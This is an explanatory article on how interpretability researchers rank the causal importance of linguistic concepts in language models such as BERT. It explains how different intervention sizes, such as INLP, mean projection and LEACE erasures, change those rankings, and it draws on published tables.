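# Comparing the causal importance of different concepts when interventions differ in size

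## What is a concept's causal importance, and what is the size of an intervention?

The causal importance of a concept is the degree to which a neural network's behaviour depends on its internal encoding of that concept. A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, estimate causal importance by intervening on the encoding: they alter it while the network runs, without changing the input, and measure how much the output changes. Ranking several concepts is harder than measuring one, because altering one concept's encoding may take a much larger intervention than altering another's, and a large effect may then reflect only the size of the intervention.

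Most of this work concerns language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign probabilities to the words that could fill a given place. For each token, the model computes a vector of d numbers and revises it in steps called layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, every layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The vector after layer 8 is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first eight layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. This vector is the token's representation at that layer. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words and is often studied in this research, has 12 layers in its standard size, with d = 768. Later layers have access to the text only through the representations, so editing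 a representation partway through the model changes the input to the layers that follow.

### Readable concepts and used concepts

The usual way to find a concept inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a representation as input and predicts the concept's label. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe that takes the representations of "The cat meows for dinner" and returns each word's part of speech (determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun). The simplest probes are linear. For a concept with two values, a linear probe multiplies each of the representation's d numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the d-dimensional space, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other.

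An accurate probe shows that the concept is readable, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) therefore recommends an intervention to measure use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander and colleagues, describes networks trained on artificial tasks that did not require the property being tested. Probes still recovered that property well above chance, even where it was distributed as random noise.

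Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied a more natural case, in BERT, in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, and it predicted number almost perfectly from both. But when they removed the probe's directions from the representation at the verb's position, BERT still chose verb forms about as well as before. Removing directions learned from masked verbs lowered its accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in the last layers. So there were at least two readable encodings of number at the verb's position, and BERT relied on only one of them. On their account, an encoding has to be readable for the model to use it, but being readable isn't sufficient.

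### Erasing, swapping and steering

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) includes the test sentence "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". The experimenters check whether BERT gives "is" a higher probability than "are" in the blank. The right answer depends on the grammatical number of "author", and the plural "teachers" is a distractor. Suppose, with invented figures, that grammatical number lies along a single direction b of length 1, that singular subjects have positive coordinates on it, and that the representation in question has the coordinate 3.

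Erasure sets that coordinate to 0 and leaves the rest of the representation alone. If BERT relied on this direction, it should now do no better than chance at choosing between "is" and "are". Erasing one direction is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the concept along another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained one probe after another, removing what each had found, until a new probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label.

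Swapping replaces the concept's value with a different one. Here it moves the coordinate from 3 to −3, and BERT should answer "are", as if the sentence had begun with "The authors". Hao and Linzen cover erasing and swapping with one formula:

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ)

Here h is the representation, h̃ the edited version, b₁ to bₘ the directions that encode grammatical number, and λ₁ to λₘ the coordinates along them. Setting α to 1 erases number, and setting it to 2 reverses the sign of each coordinate. Higher values overshoot, so α = 5 would change our coordinate from 3 to −12. With eight directions and α = 5, applied to every word of the sentence at layer 8, the share of BERT's choices that were wrong rose from 8.3 to 84.6 per cent. Another way to swap a concept's value is to run the model on a second sentence that has the desired value and copy across the relevant part of its representation.

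A swap has a counterpart in ordinary language, since one can always write the sentence with "authors", but an erasure has none. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that no English noun has its number nullified, and they suspect that this is why erasures did worse than swaps in their tests of how thoroughly each kind of edit changes its target.

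Steering adds a fixed multiple of the concept's direction to the representation, wherever that representation started. A push of 4 units towards the plural moves our coordinate from 3 to −1, and would move another subject's coordinate from −3 to −7. Researchers often get the direction by subtracting the average representation of one group of inputs from that of another. The multiplier sets the size of the intervention, and they can choose any value for it.

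Changing a direction inside a model can change its output even if the model does not normally use that direction to produce that output. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a direction in Pythia-70M, a small open model, that strongly and consistently produced plural verbs when they increased its strength at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". Without the intervention, the direction's strength followed the number of "dog", not "man", although the next verb has to agree with "man". Pythia-70M did not use the direction for that agreement.

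### Measuring the effect

The effect of an intervention is the change in behaviour that it causes, and it needs a unit. Three are common.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks the right word. It is easy to understand, but how far it can fall depends on the type of intervention. In the choice between "is" and "are", a model that has lost all information about number should still be right about half the time, so erasure can lower BERT's accuracy of 91.7% by at most about 42 points. A swap can lower it nearly to zero, so points lost to erasure and points lost to a swap are not directly comparable. Accuracy also misses any change that doesn't affect which word the model picks. If the probability of "is" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, accuracy stays the same.

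KL divergence measures such changes. It compares the model's whole distribution over words before the intervention, P, with the distribution afterwards, Q, by summing P(w) × log(P(w)/Q(w)) over all words w. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits. If "is" and "are" were the only words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a change to 0.6 and 0.4 would give a divergence of about 0.23 nats, a change to 0.5 each would give 0.37, and a full reversal would give 1.76. The divergence is zero when the distribution is unchanged. It has no fixed upper limit, but in practice it levels off once an edit has wrecked the representation. Elazar and colleagues found this with dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical role. On blanked-out words, erasing the labels and removing the same number of random directions both left BERT with 4.67 per cent accuracy and a divergence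 of 7.77, so neither accuracy nor divergence could distinguish the concept from noise.

The third unit, bits per byte, suits models that predict running text. It is the model's average prediction loss, in bits, for each byte of text, and lower is better. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, introduced an erasure method of the same name and reports a loss of 0.69 for Meta's LLaMA 7B with no intervention. Erasing part of speech at every layer raised the loss to 1.73 with the new method and to 3.24 with an older one. The unedited model's loss is the natural floor. The loss has no upper limit, since a confident wrong prediction can add any number of bits, but a useful reference point is the 2.90 scored on the same text by a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency. The older method's result is above that point, where it is hard to maintain that each further bit measures reliance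 on part of speech.

### Three meanings of size

People who call one intervention bigger than another may have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure of an intervention's size is its rank, the number of independent dimensions that an erasure removes. It is a natural choice because a representation has only d dimensions to lose, but it depends on the layer and the erasure procedure as well as the concept. When Lasri and colleagues erased the grammatical number of nouns from BERT, their procedure removed 70 directions at layer 3 and 22 at layer 4, although the concept had the same two values, singular and plural, at both layers.

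An intervention's size can also be measured by how far it moves the representations. The standard measure, called edit size here, is the average squared distance between the original and edited representations. For the formula above, it equals α² times the average of λ₁² + … + λₘ². A mirror-image swap is therefore four times the size of an erasure along the same directions, and an edit with α = 5 is 25 times the size, even though all three change the same number of directions. An edit of higher rank can have a smaller edit size. For example, erasing one direction on which the squared coordinate averages 9 gives an edit size of 9, while erasing ten directions on which it averages 0.1 each gives an edit size of 1.

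An intervention's dose, or strength setting, is also part of its size, because raising it moves the representation further. But doses have no common unit. Even within steering, a multiplier of 4 moves the representation further if the steering vector is longer. Doses are harder still to compare across methods. Among the methods Canby and colleagues compared, some set the dose as a rank, one as a multiplier, and others as a limit on how much any single coordinate of the representation may change.

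The remaining quantity is the class count, k, which is the number of values the concept's label can take. Grammatical number has two, and a fine-grained set of part-of-speech tags has 45. Although k describes the label, it can affect the size of the edit, because a linear probe for k classes usually has a separate set of weights for each class. A procedure that removes the directions the probe finds will then remove up to k of them in each round.

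Class count, rank and edit size don't rise and fall together. In the BERT experiments of Elazar and colleagues, named-entity labels (person, place, organisation and so on) had 19 classes and coarse part-of-speech tags had 12, so named entities are the larger concept by class count. But erasing named entities took 133 directions and erasing part of speech took 264, so part of speech is larger by rank. Edit size could give either order, depending on how widely BERT's representations spread along the erased directions.

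### Three meanings of importance

The meaning of "importance" is also unsettled. Its plainest meaning is a total effect, or how much behaviour changes when we remove the concept completely. An auditor would want to know this if they worried that a system which guesses people's professions from short biographies relies on gender. Belrose and colleagues ran roughly that test by erasing gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, while the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that gender hardly mattered, so even a total effect depends on which outcome we choose to measure.

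Someone steering a model cares instead about how much behaviour changes per unit of intervention. With every method that Canby and colleagues tried, a strong enough intervention also disturbed a concept it was not aimed at. For steering, a concept that responds to a small edit is therefore more useful than one with a greater total effect that appears only under a large edit. If removing concept A lowers accuracy by 30 points at an edit size of 10, and removing concept B lowers it by 12 points at an edit size of 2, A has the greater total effect, but B has the greater effect per unit, at 6 points compared with 3.

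The rate also depends on the size of the push at which one measures it. Solinsky and Pakhomov tried to save computation by ranking candidate directions by the effect of an infinitesimally small push. On one set of sentences, this method found only one of three plural-noun directions they knew from elsewhere. The two it missed had strong effects when pushed at full strength.

A third person wants to know what share of the model's overall performance each concept accounts for. Adding up total effects doesn't give these shares, because concepts overlap and one can stand in for another. Hao and Linzen found the same problem with positions in a sentence. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that "author" is singular. In sentences like this, editing the representation of the subject didn't change BERT's accuracy, and neither did editing the subject and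 "admires" together, because the information had already spread to other words. In sentences without the extra clue, editing the subject alone in the early layers made nearly every answer wrong.

Two concepts can compensate for each other in the same way. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent with both concepts, 90 with either one alone, and 50 with neither. Removing only one concept doesn't change the score, so each has a total effect of zero, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. Dividing those 40 points between the concepts requires a rule. The best-known one, the Shapley value from game theory, would give each concept 20.

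## How much can intervention size change a ranking of concepts?

Intervention size can completely change a ranking of concepts. Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to erase six concepts from BERT. Among the four concepts whose erasure affected the model most, one ranks first, second, third or last, depending on which of four reasonable calculations you use. In 2025, another team repeated half of the experiment with much smaller edits and got an order that matched none of those four rankings.

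### How amnesic probing works

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept by erasing the concept and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. Barez and colleagues point out that for this to work, a probe must be able to read the concept, and the erasure must remove the concept's information without removing much else. For the erasure, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Null It Out* to remove gender bias from word vectors.

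INLP works in rounds. In each round, the experimenter trains a linear probe to predict the concept's label. The probe's weights form a matrix W with one row per class, and its predictions depend only on the part of a representation that lies in the span of those rows. The experimenter then deletes that part, which projects the representation orthogonally onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. This moves each representation the shortest possible distance to the nullspace.

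The experimenter repeats this with new probes until none does better than guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on their word vectors and concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly before the erasure, but with only 49.3 per cent accuracy afterwards. A small nonlinear network still reached 85 per cent, so INLP prevents only linear probes from detecting a concept.

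Each round removes about one direction per class, so one round removes more directions for a concept with 41 classes than 18 rounds remove for a concept with two. Much of the difference in how many directions two erasures remove therefore comes from the labelling scheme and has little to do with BERT.

Elazar and colleagues edited the representations from BERT's last layer, just before they are used to predict words. In their main experiment, the input included the words BERT had to predict, so the task was little more than copying them, and BERT got 94 per cent right. The six concepts were dependency labels, fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, named entities, and the beginnings and ends of phrases.

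They added two checks. One is a random control, which deletes as many directions as INLP did but picks them at random. If erasing the concept does more damage than this, they conclude that the concept's directions mattered for the task. If random deletion does at least as much damage, they conclude that there is no evidence the model uses the concept.

The restoration test, which they call the selectivity control, checks whether INLP also deleted other information that correlates with the concept. They attached a 32-number vector representing the correct label to each edited representation, then retrained the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, losing the concept is enough to explain the earlier drop in accuracy. The test is lenient because a choice among 41 labels can't single out one word from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. Much of the recovered accuracy must therefore come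 from information that survived the erasure and that the retrained layer learned to use.

### One set of results, four rankings

These are the results for the four concepts whose removal lowered accuracy. The number of rounds is the number of directions divided by the number of classes.

| | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 41 | 45 | 12 | 19 |
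| Rounds of INLP | 18 | 13 | 22 | 7 |
| Directions removed, out of 768 | 738 | 585 | 264 | 133 |
| Accuracy before any edit (%) | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.00 |
| Accuracy after erasing the concept (%) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 61.92 | 83.14 |
| Accuracy after the random control (%) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 89.65 | 92.56 |
| Accuracy in the restoration test (%) | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 | 96.06 |

We can rank the concepts from these numbers in at least four ways: by the raw drop in accuracy, by the raw drop minus the drop that the random control caused, or by the raw drop divided by either the number of directions removed or the number of classes.

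| Measure (percentage points) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | Dependency, 87.1 | Fine, 81.8 | Coarse, 32.2 | Entities, 10.9 |
| Drop beyond the random control | Fine, 44.2 | Coarse, 27.7 | Entities, 9.4 | Dependency, 5.3 |
| Drop per direction removed | Fine, 0.140 | Coarse, 0.122 | Dependency, 0.118 | Entities, 0.082 |
| Drop per class | Coarse, 2.68 | Dependency, 2.12 | Fine, 1.82 | Entities, 0.57 |

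Ranking the four concepts by plain drop gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, so a reader could have predicted the order from those numbers alone. Fine and coarse part of speech both stay above named entities on all four measures. Every other pair, including every pair with dependency labels, changes order at least once.

Some of the gaps are also very small. Coarse part of speech scores 0.122 per direction, and dependency labels score 0.118. If INLP had stopped one round earlier on dependency labels, at 697 directions, and accuracy had fallen just as far, dependency labels would have scored 0.125 and come second. Combining two of the corrections, by dividing the drop beyond the random control by the number of directions, produces yet another order, with coarse part of speech first, followed by fine part of speech, entities and dependency labels.

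The ranking still depends on whether the random control is subtracted when effects are measured by KL divergence instead of accuracy. KL divergence ranks the concepts in the same order as the drop in accuracy, both before and after the control's effect is subtracted. Dependency labels again fall from first to last after the subtraction.

Elazar and colleagues did not publish any of these as a ranking of importance. They wrote that it was hard to say which concept mattered more because they had erased different portions for different concepts, and they declined to claim that dependency information is more important than part of speech. They also suspected that the number of classes explained some of the large gaps, and left controlling for that to later work.

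### Where subtraction breaks down

Subtracting the random control does not fully correct for intervention size, even though it compares two edits of the same nominal rank, because a concept's measured effect cannot exceed the accuracy left after the random edit. Removing 738 random directions from BERT leaves 30 dimensions and an accuracy of 12.3 per cent, so the extra damage from erasing dependency labels cannot exceed 12.3 points, however heavily BERT relies on them. For coarse part of speech the limit is 89.7 points. Dependency labels would have ranked third even if erasing them had reduced accuracy to zero.

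Dependency labels thus rank last mostly because of the size of the edit. Accuracy was 43 per cent lower after INLP removed dependency labels than after the random control. The corresponding drops were 78 per cent for fine part of speech, 31 per cent for coarse part of speech and 10 per cent for entities, so dependency labels would rank second by this measure.

The plain drop of 87.1 points is no more trustworthy, because accuracy for dependency labels recovered to only 73.8 per cent in the restoration test. Full recovery would be around 97 or 98 per cent rather than the original 94, since attaching the labels and retraining without erasing anything raised accuracy by three or four points. By that standard, coarse part of speech recovered more or less fully, fine part of speech fell about five points short, and dependency labels fell more than 20 points short. Elazar and colleagues attribute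 this partly to the large number of directions removed, which must have removed other information too.

The problem was most extreme in a second experiment, which blanked out each word before BERT predicted it, lowering the unedited accuracy to 57 per cent. INLP ran on dependency labels for 20 rounds of 41 directions each, a total of 820, although a BERT representation has only 768 dimensions. Removing 820 random directions turns every representation into the zero vector, so BERT has to give the same answer for every blank. This explains why erasing dependency labels and removing random directions produced exactly the same score. The difference between the two scores is zero, but this doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

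Fine part of speech had a milder form of the same problem. Removing it took out 675 directions in this experiment, and the random control alone lowered accuracy to 24.7 per cent. After subtracting the control's effect, fine part of speech had an effect of 18.7 points and coarse part of speech had an effect of 21.3, the reverse of their order when the words were visible.

### Edits that are too small

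A small intervention can also make a concept seem less important than it is. INLP removed only 36 directions for the beginnings of phrases and 22 for the ends, and accuracy with visible words rose slightly, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Elazar and colleagues took this to mean that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at that stage, and suggested that it may process them in earlier layers. Another possible explanation is that the edit was too small to have much effect.

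Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested this on a task where they knew which concepts determine the correct answer. The model reads two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and decides whether the second follows from the first. In their dataset, the answer depends on exactly two features: the relation between the swapped phrases, such as "dog" and "animal" (three classes), and whether the surrounding sentence lets a reader replace a narrower term with a broader one or only the reverse, as can happen under negation (two classes).

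Rozanova and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa with extra training that answered 79.8 per cent of the items correctly, and probes could read both features from its representations. Erasing either feature with INLP changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3 points. They then treated the correct answer itself as a concept, and erasing it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. A model cannot do this task without some encoding of the answer, so the method must have failed to erase it. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few dimensions from a large representation that holds the same information in several places. The method did not fail on every model, since erasing the answer lowered another model's accuracy by 16.5 points.

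They also tried the reverse edit, which keeps the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else. Adding back the directions for the phrase relation or the answer then raised accuracy steeply, and faster than adding random ones. Adding back the directions for the other feature did not raise it much faster than random ones. So the two features that had looked equally irrelevant under erasure differed in their effect on accuracy when the comparison started from an almost empty representation.

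A concept with few classes can rank last only because INLP never makes a large edit for it. This makes the low scores of phrase boundaries in BERT hard to interpret.

### Holding size constant

One response is to give every concept an edit of the same size. Elazar and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment on blanked-out words. For each of 11 coarse part-of-speech tags, they erased only the distinction between that tag and all the others, running INLP for 60 rounds each time to make the tags comparable. This lowered word-prediction accuracy by 5.9 points for determiners (words like "the") and 1.0 for adjectives. Random controls lowered it by at most 0.9. Differences in the rank of the edits can't explain why the effect was so much larger for determiners than for adjectives.

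*Probing via Prompting* (2022) applies the same idea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts running text. It removes attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than directions. The study identified the heads essential to each of five linguistic properties, removed the same number for each property, and measured the rise in prediction loss. For every property, removing these heads raised the loss more than removing random heads did. The ranking of the properties by loss increase did not follow their ranking by probe accuracy.

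Even when interventions are the same size, they may erase one concept entirely and leave half of another in place, especially if the model spreads the second concept over more heads or directions. The ranking then reflects how concentrated each concept is as well as how much the model depends on it.

### The 2025 re-run with smaller edits

Another response is to erase every concept fully but with as small an edit as possible. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. This method averages the representations in each class and removes the direction that joins the averages. Removing one such direction was enough to hide gender in word vectors from a linear classifier, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. For a concept with k classes, mean projection removes k − 1 directions.

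Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found a likely explanation for why INLP had scored better than mean projection on some tests of the word vectors, which had no obvious reason. The same improvements appeared when they followed mean projection with a series of random projections. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to act much like random deletions, which would mean that a large INLP erasure partly does the same thing as its random control.

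This undermines the ranking per direction in particular, because the number of directions is not the number of dimensions a concept occupies. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example in which the sign of a number S determines the label and N is unrelated noise. If a representation stores S and N separately, one round of INLP removes S. If it instead stores S + N and N, the best linear probe subtracts the second from the first to recover S. Deleting that direction leaves S + 2N, which still contains some information about S, so INLP needs a second round, after which nothing remains. Both representations hold the same information, and a single well-chosen rank-one edit would have erased the concept from either.

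In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with INLP and with two smaller erasures, mean projection and LEACE. LEACE removes all linear trace of a concept while changing the representations as little as possible. They could obtain the original data for only three of the six concepts, so the comparison excludes named entities and phrase boundaries. INLP was still in regular use. They found 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either alternative, and some of those papers use it.

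Mean projection and LEACE each removed one direction per class, for totals of 41, 45 and 12 directions. The original accuracy was again 94.12 per cent. In the table, the number before each slash is the accuracy after erasing the concept, and the number after it is the accuracy after the matching random control.

| | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
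| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| INLP (%) | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection (%) | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE (%) | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |
| Restoration test after INLP (%) | 87.1 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Restoration test after mean projection (%) | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Restoration test after LEACE (%) | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

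In the re-run, INLP failed its random control for two of the three concepts, because removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine part of speech. In the original study, erasing fine part of speech did 44.2 points more damage than the random control, the best result of any concept. In the re-run, it did 9.7 points less. The model and the concept were the same, but INLP ran for 17 rounds instead of 13. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights.

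The control was also larger than the edit it was supposed to match. INLP's 765 directions for fine part of speech overlapped, so they removed fewer than 765 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank of BERT's representations on the test data and found that it fell by 617, from 739 to 122. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so removing 765 of them would leave only three dimensions. The rank measurements are rough (the measured rank rose by 17 after one use of mean projection, and a projection cannot raise rank), but an error of that size would not explain the difference.

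With the smaller edits, these difficulties largely disappear. Removing 12 to 45 random directions lowered BERT's score by less than half a point, so subtracting this control barely changes the results. With mean projection, the drops are 28.7 points for fine part of speech, 14.6 for dependency labels and 7.3 for coarse part of speech. With LEACE, they are 23.2, 7.3 and 3.9. The ranking is the same for both methods, before and after subtraction, and it also held when the words were blanked out. In the restoration test, all three concepts now recovered to nearly 97 per cent.

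Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's score by 87 points in the original study, but by 7 or 15 here. Incomplete erasure is unlikely to explain much of that difference, because after either of the smaller edits, a new probe predicted dependency labels with 14.3 per cent accuracy, not far above the 11.4 per cent from always guessing the most common one. Most of the original 87-point drop must have come from INLP removing other information.

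The new order comes from one model and three concepts, and the published figures come from a single run, although the team reports similar results in other runs. The order is also more stable than the sizes of the drops. LEACE and mean projection removed the same number of directions, yet the drop for dependency labels was twice as large with mean projection. In the experiment with blanked-out words, LEACE left the representations closer to the originals for all three concepts and caused a smaller drop for each. Even when two edits remove the same number of directions, the one that moves the representations further tends to do more damage.

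Division also still changes whether dependency labels matter more to BERT than coarse part of speech. The two smaller methods remove one direction per class, so dividing by directions is now the same as dividing by classes. After division, mean projection gives 0.64 points for fine part of speech, 0.60 for coarse and 0.36 for dependency labels, and LEACE gives the same order.

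## How many dimensions must be removed to erase a concept?

Hiding a concept with k classes from linear probes requires removing at most k − 1 dimensions. Grammatical number takes one dimension, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags takes at most 44, compared with the hundreds that INLP removed. However, hiding even a two-class concept from a nonlinear probe can require removing most of the representation. The number of dimensions needed to control a concept differs from both.

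### When no linear probe can read a concept

The low count follows from a theorem about class means. A class mean is the average representation of all tokens that share a label. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that the class means are all equal if and only if no linear probe can predict the label better than a constant guess, which is the same prediction for every token, such as the overall frequency of each tag. They call such representations linearly guarded.

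"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the individual predictions' losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, and squared error are both convex.

If all classes have the same mean representation, no linear probe can do better than the best constant guess. A linear probe computes b + Wx from a representation x, so its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. When the class means coincide, this average is the same vector c for every class. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each class is at least as high as the loss from answering c every time. Conversely, if the means differ, a probe can improve on the best constant guess by making its output vary slightly with x along the difference between them.

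The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose one coordinate equals 1 for nine singular subjects out of ten and −9 for the tenth, with the signs reversed for plural subjects. Both class means are 0, yet a threshold at 0 gets 90 per cent of the labels right. A probe trained with cross-entropy would not learn that threshold, because a constant guess minimizes its loss.

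The number of dimensions to remove depends on what it takes to make the class means coincide. An edit that replaces each point x with Px + b, where P is a matrix, also sends each class mean m to Pm + b. The edited means therefore coincide exactly when P sends every difference between a class mean and the overall mean to zero. With k classes there are k of these differences, but weighted by class frequency they add up to zero, so any one follows from the rest and together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. P only has to remove the dimensions they span. If three class means lie on a line, for example, removing one dimension is enough.

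The totals of 41, 45 and 12 directions in the 2025 re-run of the BERT experiment are each one more than the theorem requires.

### The smallest edit that works

Many different projections remove the same k − 1 dimensions. They agree on the directions in which points move, but not on how far. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest edit size:

r(x) = x − A⁺ΠA(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, A is the inverse square root of the representations' covariance matrix, and A⁺ reverses A. The calculation has three steps:

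1. Subtract the mean and multiply by A. This is called whitening, and it makes the representations vary equally in all directions, with no correlation between coordinates.
2. Apply Π, the orthogonal projection onto the span of the whitened differences between class means. This picks out the part of the representation that correlates with the label.
3. Multiply that part by A⁺ to undo the whitening, then subtract it from the original representation.

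Belrose and colleagues use an example with four equally common points in two dimensions. We can label each point singular or plural. The first coordinate is unrelated to the label. The second coordinate is the first plus 1 for singular points and the first minus 1 for plural points.

| Label | Original | Whitened | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
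| Singular | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Plural | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so we remove the vertical dimension. An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to 0. This moves two points by 2 and leaves the other two in place, so the edit size is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

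LEACE does better, with an edit size of 1. Whitening turns the four points into the corners of a square and the vertical direction into (−0.45, 0.89). Along that direction, both singular points have the coordinate 1 and both plural points have −1. Undoing the whitening turns one unit in that direction back into one vertical unit, so LEACE lowers the singular points by 1 and raises the plural points by 1.

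Both edits remove one dimension and leave singular and plural points indistinguishable. The orthogonal projection puts the points on the horizontal axis, at right angles to the direction of movement. LEACE puts them on a sloping line, which makes it an oblique projection. The slope preserves what the first coordinate implies about the second, which an orthogonal projection discards. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE remains the smallest edit even if one weights directions differently when measuring distance.

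These four points have the same layout as Jin and colleagues' example, in which INLP needs two rounds and leaves nothing behind. For a two-class concept, LEACE uses the same kind of linear probe as INLP to measure how far to move each point, but moves the point along the difference between the class means.

Even minimal erasures of equal rank can differ in size from one concept to another. If the experimenter can look up each token's label, the smallest possible edit subtracts the token's class mean and adds back the overall mean. The size of this edit is the average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean. LEACE doesn't look up labels, so it usually moves points further. For a two-class concept, its edit size is that minimum divided by R², the share of the label's variance that a linear probe can explain. Erasing a binary concept therefore takes one dimension, but the edit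 is larger when the class means are far apart or a linear probe predicts the label poorly.

### Seventeen dimensions or 360

Belrose and colleagues tested both methods on part of speech in BERT, using 18 coarse tags. They erased the tags from one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how well BERT predicted words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and even then a new probe could predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

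Erasing part of speech from BERT had the greatest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, whose effect was mild up to layer 8. INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, which makes it hard to attribute its effect to the concept, so Belrose and colleagues conclude that BERT's reliance on part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. The size of an edit can therefore distort comparisons between layers as well as between concepts.

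Another possible explanation for LEACE's weak effect in the early layers is that later layers recover the part of speech from nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves behind. Editing a single layer can't rule this out.

### Equal rank, unequal damage

Concept scrubbing deals with that problem by erasing the concept at every layer. The experimenter fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited representations through to the next layer, and fits LEACE again there. Each edit changes the representations that later layers receive, so edits fitted separately to the untouched model might miss part of the concept. INLP is too destructive for this procedure because applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

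Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models in the LLaMA and Pythia families, fitting the edits on about four million tokens and testing them on another four million. They compared LEACE with Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), an older method based on orthogonal projection, and with removing random dimensions. The results are in bits per byte, and the last column gives the score of a predictor based only on token frequency.

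| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

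Across the seven models, SAL increased loss by 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE did. An experimenter using only SAL would have overestimated how much these models rely on part of speech.

A difference in rank can't explain the gap. SAL normally lets the user choose how many dimensions to remove, but this experiment used a version that removes exactly as many as the differences between class means span. LEACE and the random control remove the same number. At any given layer, SAL and LEACE also move representations along the same directions, but by different distances. SAL, like the orthogonal projection in the example with four points, ignores correlations between coordinates. It also doesn't subtract the overall mean first, so it deletes whatever part of that mean lies along the erased directions.

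LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen a vector, and at certain layers of some models the representations grew until the calculation failed. At those layers, Belrose and colleagues blended LEACE with SAL just enough to stop the total variance from growing. A blend of two projections that remove the same dimensions removes only those dimensions, so the ranks remained equal.

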